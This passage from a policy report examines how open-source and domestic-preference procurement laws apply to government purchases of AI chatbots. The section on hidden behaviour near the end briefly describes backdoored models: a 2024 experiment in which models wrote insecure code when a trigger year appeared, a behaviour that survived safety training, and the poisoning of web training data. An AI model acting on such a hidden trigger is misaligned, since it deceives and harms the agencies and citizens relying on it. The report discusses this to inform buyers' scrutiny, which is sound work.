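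The available figures for Germany mostly cover the period before the federal preference took effect in 2024. *Viel Public Money wenig Public Code* (2025), a talk at the open-source conference FrOSCon, used government replies to members of parliament. Of 968 federal software development contracts between December 2021 and March 2025, authorities commissioned 196 (20%) as open source and published the results of 74. These contracts concern new code, whereas the 2024 preference covers all software that federal authorities newly acquire.

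More recent figures show how much proprietary software remains. In *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen* (2026), the government listed its 2025 spending on software licences by ministry. The figures add up to about €629 million, excluding the intelligence services and almost all of the chancellery. At the end of 2025, the interior ministry and its agencies had 74,349 workplaces with Microsoft licences, of which 10,821 also had alternatives such as LibreOffice or openDesk, an open-source office suite. These figures don't show whether officials compared products before buying, and many of the licences may come from contracts signed before the preference took effect.

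Practical obstacles also kept the German preference from working at first. In 2019, according to a message on an FSFE mailing list, the government still held that procurement law did not allow buyers to favour open source in tenders. heise online's *Administration* reports that the old contract templates for IT purchases effectively shut open-source firms out of many tenders, because adapting the terms took more effort than many firms could or would make. Officials revised the templates in September 2025, more than a year after the preference became law, and made open source the default. The industry association Bitkom points out that authorities can still buy other software. The new templates may well help open-source bidders more than the law alone did, since officials start from a template every time they buy.

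Courts can do more than an ombudsman, but only if someone sues. Palantir had the money and motive to sue the US Army over the American preference for commercial products. When a breach of a preference law hurts the chances of an open-weight model that nobody sells, no supplier loses a contract, so the breach may never reach a judge.

### How AI arrives without a tender

A preference law has no effect on AI that enters an office without a purchasing decision, even if officials follow the law. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. The employees described a standard six-step process for buying AI, from stating a need, through a competition, to a contract, but much of the AI in their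 cities had skipped several steps.

Cost thresholds were one reason some AI tools bypassed the usual procurement process. City rules let employees buy cheap items at their own discretion with a government purchasing card, and many AI tools are cheap or free. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. An IT director in another city said his department had little control over purchases below a certain amount and often learned of them only afterwards. Companies, foundations and universities donated other tools. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology for free.

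Cities also "piggybacked", adopting contracts that other governments had already negotiated. This saves a small city the work of a tender, but it often leaves no chance to add terms. If the first government gave no weight to openness or local supply, every city that adopts its contract gets a system chosen without regard to either.

Johnson and colleagues found the cities through professional contacts, and large cities are over-represented. The interviews show that these routes exist and that officials worry about them, but they don't show what share of the AI that cities use comes through each route.

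AI can also come as a new feature in software that an office already has. On its purchasing page, *Buy SI* (the US government now calls AI "super intelligence"), GSA reminds agencies that they may already have AI through existing tools or cloud platforms. German ministries listed Google Search and Microsoft's Edge browser among the free services they use, and both now have AI built in. Italian law requires the comparison before a purchase, and Germany's preference covers "newly acquired" software, so an assistant that appears in an update may not trigger either rule. The ministry in the earlier example could gain a letter-drafting chatbot this way without writing a tender.

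A small contract can determine what a government agency buys later. In a complaint to AgID's ombudsman, a citizen objected to a €5,856 contract from a regional environment agency in Piedmont. The agency had hired a Microsoft partner to study whether it could move its documents to SharePoint, a Microsoft product, allegedly without comparing open-source options. Such a study may leave only one product under consideration when an agency makes a larger purchase.

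The gap in procurement law can also help open models. According to *Vergabeverfahren zur Bereitstellung, Entwicklung und Änderung von Computersoftware* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, an authority that downloads free open-source software has not made a paid contract, so procurement law does not apply. The same reasoning should cover a model whose weights anyone can download. An authority that pays a firm to adapt or maintain the software normally has to hold a competition for that work. For the highest federal authorities, EU-wide rules apply to contracts worth €140,000 or more. A ministry with its own servers and engineers could therefore start using an open-weight model without a tender. Most of the American cities in the interviews lacked the staff to do this.

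Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, in which IT staff assess a tool before anyone may use it. This review can catch free and donated tools that a tender would miss. It works best where all requests pass through one system. An analyst in a city that does this was fairly confident of catching every AI system, but most of the other cities had no process as centralised.

### The OneGov discounts

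The US federal government has made the cheap route official. Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices with suppliers for the whole government. The deals for AI chatbots began in August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. GSA later explained that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to "a lengthy acquisition". These were the terms in late November 2026:

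| Supplier and product | Price to agencies | Until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage charges | December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage charges | January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

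No price preference could make a rival competitive with the prices in the last three rows. A 20% preference like China's would let a favoured rival charge up to 59 cents against Google's 47. Award criteria would not close the gap either, because under the scoring formula used earlier, a rival asking $50,000 would get almost none of the 50 points for price, and a ten-point lead on openness would make up little of the difference.

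A losing competitor might argue that such an offer is abnormally low, but Italian judges have not been receptive to that argument for software. Fondazione Inarcassa's *Rubrica aggiornamento giurisprudenziale n. 8/2025* (2025) quotes a 2011 ruling in which a Rome court held that free licences are neither unusual nor exceptional. The court reasoned that a supplier often cares less about immediate payment than about gaining experience and the commercial benefits of having its product in use.

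AI suppliers have begun charging agencies more. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that agencies were struggling with their dependence on promotional prices when Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with a discount on usage in October, a month after OpenAI made the same change. A GSA official told FedScoop that the limited-time AI offers had saved the government $1.4 billion, which is probably an overstatement because agencies would not have bought as much at full price.

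Once OpenAI charges for usage, comparing prices becomes meaningful again. Suppose a year's work has a list price of 100 and an agency pays OpenAI 50. A favoured rival with a 20% preference would win at any price below 62.50. But to switch, the agency would have to retrain staff and rebuild whatever it had connected to ChatGPT, costs it did not face when it accepted the $1 offer.

A requirement that applies before an offer reaches agencies is harder for suppliers to get round by cutting their prices. GSA tells agencies that cloud suppliers must have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it, and a lower price does not exempt them. All five developers are also American, though the White House's policy of buying American AI may have had little effect on this.

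### When a preference can still decide

There seems to be no well-documented tender in which a preference for open-source, domestic or certified products decided which AI model won. China's price preference has had little chance to do so, because the main American chatbots are not sold there. France comes closer to an example. In April 2026 the government's digital directorate ordered every ministry to plan how it would end its dependence on non-European technology, including AI platforms, by that autumn. Critics such as Castro object that the order puts sovereignty ahead of officials' daily productivity (*France’s Digital Sovereignty Push Prioritizes Protectionism Over Productivity*). The order shows what the government intends, but not which models its ministries now use.

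Exclusions have the clearest effect on which model governments use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices. Because these bans governed use, they applied whatever the app cost and however it got onto a device. A 20% price preference would have had no effect because the app was free.

Preferences therefore have a strong effect when they limit which products officials may use or a central buyer may offer. They have a weak effect when they only add points or ask for a reason at the end. Central buyers matter most, because one decision about a framework contract affects every office that orders from it. A preference can also work when officials write down what they need, if someone outside the purchasing office checks whether the description simply fits the present supplier. These conclusions rest partly on evidence from ordinary software, and preferences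 could have more or less effect on AI. Free offers and built-in AI features make a preference easier to avoid, but open-weight models give officials an alternative they can try without paying anyone.

The next opportunity for a preference law to change which AI U.S. federal agencies use comes in February and March 2027, when the Google, xAI and Perplexity offers end. Agencies that use them will have to renew, switch or stop. A preference would matter then only if the law treated a renewal as a new purchase and agencies knew what leaving would cost before the old price ran out.

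## Can an opaque model qualify as open source?

When an open-source preference applies to a purchase, the ministry must decide which chatbots count as open source. Legislators wrote the usual definition for programs that people write line by line, and it is unclear how it applies to a model. If a developer can meet the definition while keeping its training data and methods secret, the ministry can obey the law and still buy a chatbot whose training nobody outside the company can examine.

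### Why source code is a poor test for a model

To qualify under most of these laws, software must have available source code and a licence to use, study, change and share it. Germany's federal rule states the same conditions in reverse, directing authorities to prefer open source to software whose source code is not public or whose licence restricts its use, sharing or modification.

The source-code condition stops a company from publishing only the compiled version of a program, which anyone can run but hardly anyone can read. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. It requires a supplier to publish the version that a programmer would choose to work on when changing the program. OSI repeats this rule in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

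Weights pass that test for only some changes. Suppose the ministry's chatbot keeps telling students that they cannot claim housing benefit, although the rules changed last year. The ministry can train the published weights further on a few hundred correct answers, which is how most firms adapt someone else's model, so for this repair the weights are the form that people prefer to modify. But the ministry can't find out whether the mistake came from an old handbook in the training data, or which other outdated rules the model learned from it. The developer could search its data for the handbook, remove it and train the model again, but an outsider would need the data and the training code to do that.

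The ministry also can't confirm that the weights came from the process the developer describes. With an ordinary program, an expert can recompile the published source code and check that the result matches what the supplier delivered. But OSI acknowledges that even a model's creators struggle to repeat its training reliably, and each attempt to retrain a large model is very expensive.

### OSI's definition for AI

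OSI published a separate definition for AI on 28 October 2024. The text, on the website of the Open Source Initiative, keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, and adds that nobody can exercise them without three things:

- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system";
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
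- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings.

The same requirements apply to a whole system, a model or a set of weights, so a developer can't call its weights "open source" without releasing the training code.

The developer must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list the data that others can download or buy. It does not always have to publish the data itself. OSI's FAQ goes further than the definition by including "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer must provide, whereas the definition requires a list of public data and where to find it. A developer that met the other requirements but linked to public data instead of sharing it would seem to satisfy the definition but not the FAQ.

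Under the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition, developers may keep training data private if they cannot lawfully share it. A hospital could train a model on patient records and call it open source, although no outsider will ever see a record. OSI argues that a thorough description of the data would let users understand the model's biases and let another hospital assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

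The OSI definition is hard for a public buyer to enforce. OSI reviews only legal terms, not individual AI systems, so a ministry that wrote the definition into a tender would have to judge for itself whether a description is "sufficiently detailed", and defend that judgement if a losing bidder complained.

### The EU exemption

The EU AI Act has an easier test for a different purpose. It exempts the developers of some open-source models from certain documentation duties. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish its training code or data.

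The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, set strict conditions for the licence. A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, caps the number of users or requires some users to buy a commercial licence. It may require credit to the developer or distribution under the same terms. The guidelines also allow reasonable safety limits on use, which OSI does not, because its definition requires freedom to use the system "for any purpose".

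Two limits keep the exemption from covering every secretive developer. An exempt developer must still publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Models that pose "systemic risk" get no exemption, and the act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A small model used to draft letters could therefore be exempt, while the most capable open-weight models are not.

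The developer of a closed model has to give documentation to the companies that build on it, but an exempt developer does not. An open-weight model may therefore come with less written information about how it was made than a closed one. No law requires a ministry to treat an exempt model as open source when it buys, but a supplier can cite the exemption in its bid, and an official without technical staff may well accept it.

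### The three terms in the GSA clause

The final GSA clause divides "open" AI into three defined terms. This is how Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes them:

| Term | What the public can get | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Open Model | Architecture, weights, all the main code (training, validation, inference and data processing), and the training, validation and testing datasets | No condition beyond being available "for inspection" |
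| Open-Weight Model | Weights, but not the training code and data behind them | No condition |
| Open-LLM Component | A component's source code | Anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute it |

GSA is stricter than OSI about data and looser about licences. The hospital's model could be open source under OSI's definition, but it could not be a Fully Open Model, because the patient records are private. If a university published every dataset and every line of code but prohibited commercial use, its model could be a Fully Open Model but not open source under OSI's definition. GSA's choice suits an agency that mainly wants outsiders to be able to inspect the model better than one that wants to change the model or hand it to another contractor.

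Some models do not clearly fit any one term. A developer might publish a model's weights and training code but keep its data private, and it is unclear whether that is still an Open-Weight Model. The third term also raises the earlier difficulty again, since a contractor could argue that a freely licensed weights file is a component "in source code form". That argument looks weak, because GSA created a separate term for models released only as weights.

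### Four products against four definitions

Apertus, in the last row of the table, is a language model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 with its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models, and Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. "Opaque pass" marks each place where a product can qualify even though outsiders cannot see how its developer trained the model.

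| Product | Usual software definition | OSI definition | EU AI Act exemption | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source interface to a closed model | Opaque pass, if the buyer looks only at the interface | Fails | Fails | Interface may be an Open-LLM Component; the model has no open status |
| Open-weight model, restrictive licence (Llama) | Fails on the licence | Fails | Fails on the licence | Open-Weight Model |
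| Open-weight model, permissive licence (Mixtral) | Opaque pass, if weights count as source code | Fails on the missing parts | Opaque pass, unless it poses systemic risk | Open-Weight Model |
| Fully open model (Apertus) | Passes | Very likely passes | Passes | Fully Open Model |

Whether the interface qualifies depends on how the ministry describes the purchase. If the ministry asks for "a chatbot", a rival can fairly point out that the model writing the letters is secret. The supplier has a better chance if the tender separates the software from the online service behind it. The supplier can then publish the software and argue that the ministry is only paying for access to the model, not acquiring it. A preference that covers "newly acquired software", as Germany's does, might not apply to the model.

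The permissively licensed model raises a harder question. Advocates of open source want public bodies to be able to inspect their software and to leave their supplier. Published weights make leaving much easier, because the ministry can move the model to another host or keep running it after the developer stops supporting it, but they help much less with inspection. A court would probably accept weights as source code if it thought the law was mainly meant to reduce dependence on suppliers, but probably not if it thought the purpose was scrutiny.

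Both loopholes follow from the wording of the laws, but they remain hypothetical for now, since no well-documented AI tender seems to have depended on an open-source preference. A supplier that wants the contract still has a strong incentive to try them.

### Openwashing and how to measure it

Openwashing means calling a model open while withholding what people normally expect an open model to provide. Public buyers do it too, perhaps without noticing. When GSA announced an arrangement with Meta in September 2025, it described the Llama models as "open source" and told agencies that they could keep full control over their data. An agency that runs Llama on its own servers does keep that control, but Llama is not open source by most of the definitions above. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, the kind of threshold that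 the Commission's guidelines rule out. Under the clause that GSA wrote a year later, Llama would be an Open-Weight Model.

Llama 2 had also failed when OSI's volunteers tried out the new definition on existing models:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

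Mixtral failed even though Mistral released it under the permissive Apache licence, so the reason must have been what Mistral did not release. BLOOM and the other models in the middle row had the opposite problem, because their developers published a lot but attached conditions that OSI does not accept. OSI describes these results as part of a learning process, not as certifications, and most of the models are now several generations old.

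Other schemes grade openness by degree. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) mentions the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three tiers. The lowest, called "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation. The middle tier adds the code for training and running the model, and the highest adds the datasets. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise a model as an "Open Model" while keeping its training code and data secret.

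The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rates a model as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including its training data, weights, code, licence, scientific documentation and ease of access. The index grew out of work by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who assessed about 45 text and image systems on 14 such features in 2024. They found that many models marketed as open source were open-weight at best, and that developers often withheld information about their data.

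Ratings on individual items are more useful to a buyer than a total score. GSA's definition of a Fully Open Model contains nine items: the architecture, the weights, four kinds of code and three datasets. Developers of open-weight models typically publish three of them, the architecture, the weights and the code for running the model. A developer that withholds only its training data would score eight out of nine, the same as one that withholds only its testing data. But the ministry that wanted to trace the housing-benefit mistake could do so only with the second developer's model.

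### What GSA's categories change, and Nvidia's objection

Under the GSA clause, these categories affect how foreign models are treated. GSA's March draft prohibited all foreign AI components, including, as Pullin and colleagues note, open-source model components. In the June draft, GSA asked contractors to maximise their use of American-controlled models and allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source ones, if they posed no risk of foreign control.

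In the final clause, contractors do not have to pass the terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control down to subcontractors where those terms concern a Fully Open Model or an Open-LLM Component. Will reports that this exception does not cover models for which only the weights are published.

Suppose an American agency's main contractor hires another company to host a chatbot. If the host runs Apertus, and Apertus meets the definition of a Fully Open Model, the main contractor can leave the foreign-control terms out of the subcontract even though Apertus is Swiss. If the host runs a foreign model whose developer publishes only the weights, the main contractor must include those terms. The rest of the clause, including the protection of government data, applies to the host in both cases. The exception covers only the terms of the subcontract, so it does not by itself cancel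 the main contractor's own obligations to the government.

The idea seems to be that who made a model matters less if anyone can check how they made it. That is sensible, but the definition requires only that outsiders be able to inspect the model, and nobody may have done so. The developers of Apertus trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. An agency could search that much text for a particular handbook, but it could never read it all.

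Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run large AI models and publishes open-weight models of its own, objected to how the June draft treated people who put a model online and have no further part in what happens to it. The draft assigned duties by role, including developer, so a contractor that downloaded a model would have needed its publisher to accept government terms. A publisher with no government contract and no payment has little reason to do so. Will reports that Nvidia concluded the rule would shut open publishers out of government contracting. Bruce Andrews, the company's chief external affairs officer, called this "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends", since the publisher might never receive any government data. ACT likewise asked GSA to exclude open-source and open-weight developers who host nothing.

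GSA largely gave way. It dropped the definitions of the roles, and a firm now counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data in connection with the contract. This is close to the principle Andrews proposed over the summer, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia did not respond when Will asked for its view of the final text.

The remaining dispute is over the difference in treatment between fully open and open-weight models. In July Nvidia and more than 230 other companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models, which it describes as models that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". The letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe either, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open models protect customers from dependence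 on one provider.

Most of that is right, but "inspect" overstates what anyone can learn from the weights. Andrews's principle is also incomplete. It covers who might leak or misuse an agency's files, and the publisher of a downloaded model is irrelevant to that risk. But it doesn't cover faults that the developer built in, deliberately or not, which remain in the weights whichever server runs them. GSA has a reason to set stricter requirements for a model when nobody can see how its developer trained it.

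The companies would have a stronger complaint about the comparison with closed models. A closed American model can satisfy the terms on foreign control without disclosing anything, whereas a foreign developer has to publish its data to qualify for the exception. GSA's categories therefore encourage openness only among foreign models.

### Should the definition require the training data?

The GSA and OSI definitions differ most on data, and people who care about open source are also divided on it. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, criticized the OSI definition in November 2024 for permitting secret training data. He argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data programs the model. Others have argued that a model is neither transparent nor secure if nobody can reproduce it in full.

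OSI rejects the comparison with source code. It says that people program software such as the Linux kernel, whereas a model acquires its abilities during training in ways that even its developers often cannot explain. OSI also asked volunteers which parts they would need in order to modify a system, and they ranked the training and data-processing code above the data itself.

The more serious objection to requiring developers to publish their training data is legal. All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, points out that the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining allow a developer to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. A developer who had to publish the dataset would have to break the law or give up the data. Privacy law creates the same conflict for medical records. OSI adds that the public domain differs between countries, so a developer may be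 sure it can legally use a text at home but unsure whether it can share that text abroad. OSI also fears that such a requirement would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche while closed developers kept training on everything.

Developers have shown that some models can meet the strict rule. Pythia and OLMo came with their training data, and Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on public sources, excluding websites that had opted out. But none of these models matches the best commercial ones. A ministry that required public training data would have few models to choose from, and might have none for some demanding tasks, though it may lose little if it only needs help with routine letters.

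Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides asking for different things. OSI based its definition on what people need to *modify* a system, and it is defensible for that purpose, since a firm can adapt a model very well without its training data. A public body often needs to *check* a system, and then the data matters more. If an applicant claims that a benefits chatbot treats people from one region unfairly, a statement that the developer used "web pages, filtered for quality" will not help the official who has to investigate. Even with the fuller description that OSI requires, the official would know where to look but not always what the data contains.

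The legal objection is also somewhat weaker when the aim is checking. Copyright and privacy law make it hard to publish a dataset, but a developer may be able to let an examiner search it under a duty of confidence. A model whose data is open only to private inspection would not be a Fully Open Model under the GSA clause, and the inspection would not help it meet OSI's definition. The official with the complaint might still learn more from that model than from one that qualifies as open source but withholds its unshareable data.

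## Can a foreign model qualify as domestic?

Few companies can afford to train a capable model from scratch, but many can afford to download a published one and adapt it, for example by training it further. The result is called a derived model. If its maker and the original model's developer are from different countries, a law that favors domestic products needs a rule for deciding the derived model's nationality, and most such laws have none.

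### Six tests, one chatbot

Suppose a domestic company owned by the country's citizens bids to supply a ministry with a chatbot. The company downloaded Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained it further on the country's laws and a few thousand official letters, and runs it in a data centre near the capital.

| Test | What the buyer asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Where is the bidder registered? | Domestic |
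| Ownership | Who controls the bidder? | Domestic |
| Place of training | Where did the model learn? | Mostly abroad, the last part at home |
| Origin of the base model | Who trained the model the bidder started from? | Foreign |
| Origin of components | Where do the parts come from? | Depends on how the law counts them |
| Place of hosting | Where does the model run? | Domestic |

Incorporation and ownership describe the seller, so they would be the same whether the company had trained its own model or put its logo on an unmodified copy of Qwen.

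A test based on the place of training needs a threshold. If Alibaba used 10²⁴ computing operations and the national company added 10²¹, the national company did about a thousandth of the computing. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set a threshold for another purpose. As a rough rule, they treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original computing effort. The national company would need over 300 times as much training to reach that threshold. A threshold low enough to include it might also include a company that made only cosmetic changes.

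Preference laws for manufactured goods usually measure domestic content by the cost of components. The US Department of Defense's purchasing rules include import duty and transport to the place of assembly in that cost. Downloading Qwen incurs no licence fees, transport or duty, so a cost test read literally would value the most important part of the chatbot at zero, and the product would look almost entirely domestic. A law could require buyers to estimate what the base model would have cost to build, but bidders would argue about the estimates.

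A DoD rule that treats components of unknown origin as foreign would carry over to AI quite well, because a supplier could not benefit from not naming its base model.

### GSA's American-only draft

GSA's draft clause of March 2026 combined several of these tests. It required contractors to "use only American AI Systems", defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned foreign components, including any that non-US entities had manufactured, developed or controlled.

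The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the draft gave no test for "produced". Baker Botts, another law firm, illustrated the problem with a typical system: an American company develops the model, workers in Kenya label the training data, research labs around the world supply open-source components, a factory in Taiwan makes the chips, and the servers stand in Virginia. The definition did not make clear whether that system was American.

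The ban on components was clearer and harsher. It set no minimum size and made no exception for open-source code, so one small foreign part could disqualify a product. If an American company had trained its own model and run it with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program started by a Bulgarian developer, a strict contracting officer could have rejected the product. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* named DeepSeek and Qwen as models that might be "out" for federal contractors. GSA presumably had those models in mind, but the draft treated a French model or a Canadian software library the same way.

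This was much stricter than the ordinary rules for the same contracts. The Trade Agreements Act lets suppliers on GSA's schedule offer products from designated countries that have a trade agreement with the United States, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

The draft also would have required contractors to disclose whether anyone had modified or configured a system, American or foreign, to comply with a non-US regulatory framework. For example, they would have had to disclose that an American model had been adjusted to meet the EU AI Act.

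### What replaced it in June and October

In June GSA replaced the ban with the duty to "maximize" the use of American-controlled models. The draft set criteria for them, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, summarise as follows:

- An entity incorporated in the United States, and subject to its law, develops, manages and operates the model.
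- No foreign government can compel disclosure of government data, or of operational details that could compromise the model.
- No entity under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government develops or operates the core model, the data storage or the generation of answers.

An American company that had adapted Qwen would have done badly under this draft. Qwen is the core of the product, so the draft's allowance for incidental foreign parts would not have covered it, and the list of adversary governments that the draft used includes China. If the company had adapted a French model instead, the adversary rule would not have applied, and the outcome would have depended on whether adapting a model counts as "developing" it, which the draft left unclear. The draft also did not explain how far a contractor had to go to "maximize", so it discouraged models that failed the criteria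 without clearly forbidding them.

PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the move towards screening foreign ownership by risk. But the software industry association BSA wanted GSA to remove the foreign restrictions on open-source components altogether.

According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA asked for public comment on whether its draft AI contract clause dealt with changes to a model that could covertly affect data, outputs or decisions "without changing the contracting entity". Incorporation and ownership tests cannot detect such changes, because the company that signed the contract stays the same.

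The October clause still contains terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, though contractors need not pass them down to subcontractors for fully open models and open-source components. A model may lose that exception when it is adapted. A Fully Open Model must have public training datasets, so if a subcontractor trains Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, further on an agency's confidential letters, the adapted model arguably no longer qualifies. The subcontractor would then face the foreign-control terms because it had trained a foreign model on an American agency's data.

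### The federal order against DeepSeek

While GSA was loosening its test, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted one based partly on which model a product was developed from. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that DHS, in a notice published on 20 October, ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

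The phrase about third parties closes a gap in the state bans, which could miss a DeepSeek model sold under another name. It would probably cover R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that the American company Perplexity released in 2025 after further training to remove Chinese censorship. But "developed using" could apply much more broadly, to a new model trained on answers from DeepSeek's model, or to an ordinary accounting program written with DeepSeek's help, even though that program contains no part of the model.

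DeepSeek has published models that started from Meta's Llama and were trained on R1's answers. They would count as American under a test based on the base model, but the DHS order still covers them because they are DeepSeek's products.

*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. An agency can search its devices for an app called DeepSeek, but it needs the supplier's help to learn which model a product with a different name uses.

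### South Korea's from-scratch rule

South Korea had to decide how much foreign material a national model may contain. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build national foundation models with state-supplied computing power and data. The government wanted the teams to train the models from scratch.

Around the new year, outsiders began comparing the teams' published models with Chinese ones. The head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI alleged that Upstage's model derived from one by the Chinese company Zhipu, because some of their parameters were similar. Upstage then showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public session, and the accuser apologised for not checking the claim strictly enough. The similarity was weak evidence because certain small sets of parameters can look alike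 even in separately trained models.

The finding against Naver Cloud held up. Its model used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, including Alibaba's weights. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that the language model can process. Naver replied that it had built the core language model itself and could replace the encoder. SK Telecom also faced questions about code resembling DeepSeek's, but that code ran the finished model and had no bearing on who had trained it.

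On 15 January 2026 the ministry ruled that Naver Cloud failed the independence requirement, although its overall score was among the top four. NC AI was eliminated because its score was too low. The ministry allowed teams to borrow published designs, but at a minimum they had to start with blank weights and do the training themselves.

The national company with its adapted Qwen would fail that rule, since all the model's weights began as Alibaba's. An examiner can check compliance, as Upstage's logs showed, but only with the developer's cooperation. However, a team could train a model from scratch on text generated by a Chinese model and still pass. The ministry was also awarding development support, and its ruling does not stop a Korean agency from buying a derived model.

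### Russia's software register

Russia asks a different question, namely who holds the rights. Since 2016 it has kept a register of domestic software, and state bodies may generally buy a foreign product only if they can justify it, for example because nothing on the register does the job. This is a far greater advantage than a few points in a tender. To get a product listed, a company must show, among other things, that:

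- Russian citizens or majority-Russian organisations hold the exclusive rights;
- less than 30% of the revenue from the product goes to foreigners under licences and similar contracts;
- nobody can force updates on it or control it from abroad;
- a Russian organisation without majority foreign ownership supports and maintains it.

None of these conditions depends on who wrote the original code, and several well-known registered products are based on international open-source projects. Astra Linux, an operating system used across the Russian state, is based on Debian, and the database Postgres Pro is based on PostgreSQL. Open-source licences are free, so even a product that consists mostly of foreign code can stay under the 30% limit.

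The same reasoning applies to models. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, disclosed in 2025 that it had trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the weights of a Qwen model. The criteria above would not obviously keep such a model off the register, provided that Yandex met the ownership conditions. It is unclear how many registered AI products have foreign base models, since the criteria give applicants little reason to disclose this.

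The register addresses the danger that Russia faced after 2022, when Western suppliers withdrew support and updates. A Russian company can keep maintaining a Debian-based system even if Debian's developers object. One can still regard listing such systems as domestic as a loophole, and Russian officials who hoped for a home-grown industry might.

### What the label says about hidden behaviour

The ministry worries about Qwen partly because Alibaba, perhaps under pressure from its government, might have trained it to slant its answers or to misbehave when given a secret cue.

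Most domestic labels don't cover what a foreign developer trained into a model. The national company passes the tests of incorporation, ownership and hosting even though the weights still contain whatever Alibaba put into them. Further training might weaken an unwanted behaviour that the company knows about, as Perplexity tried to do with censorship, but the company can't target one it hasn't found. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

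A from-scratch rule like Korea's gives the ministry more assurance because it excludes models whose weights a foreign company trained. But outsiders can still plant material on websites that a domestic developer later uses as training data, and the developer may have its own reasons to slant the answers.

Defenders of derived models reply that control over hosting and updates matters more than a model's origin. The ministry has more control over an adapted Qwen on its own machines than over a wholly domestic chatbot that the supplier hosts and updates every month without notice. GSA's June draft moved some way towards this view by requiring contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, whatever its origin.

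The reply is right about confidentiality and continuity, and Russia's conditions on updates and support rest on much the same idea. It is weaker on behaviour already in the weights, which matters more for some jobs than others. A civil servant who reads each drafted letter before sending it will catch many slanted sentences, but may miss a slight, consistent bias across thousands of letters. If the ministry uses the same model to write software, or lets it act on its own in the ministry's systems, one hidden behaviour could do damage before anyone notices. For that work, the buyer has good reason to ask about the model's ancestry, and the answer should go back to the first base model and include any model whose outputs were used as training data. If the supplier cannot give that answer, the buyer should treat the model as DoD treats parts of unknown origin.

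## What can a government check with each kind of access?

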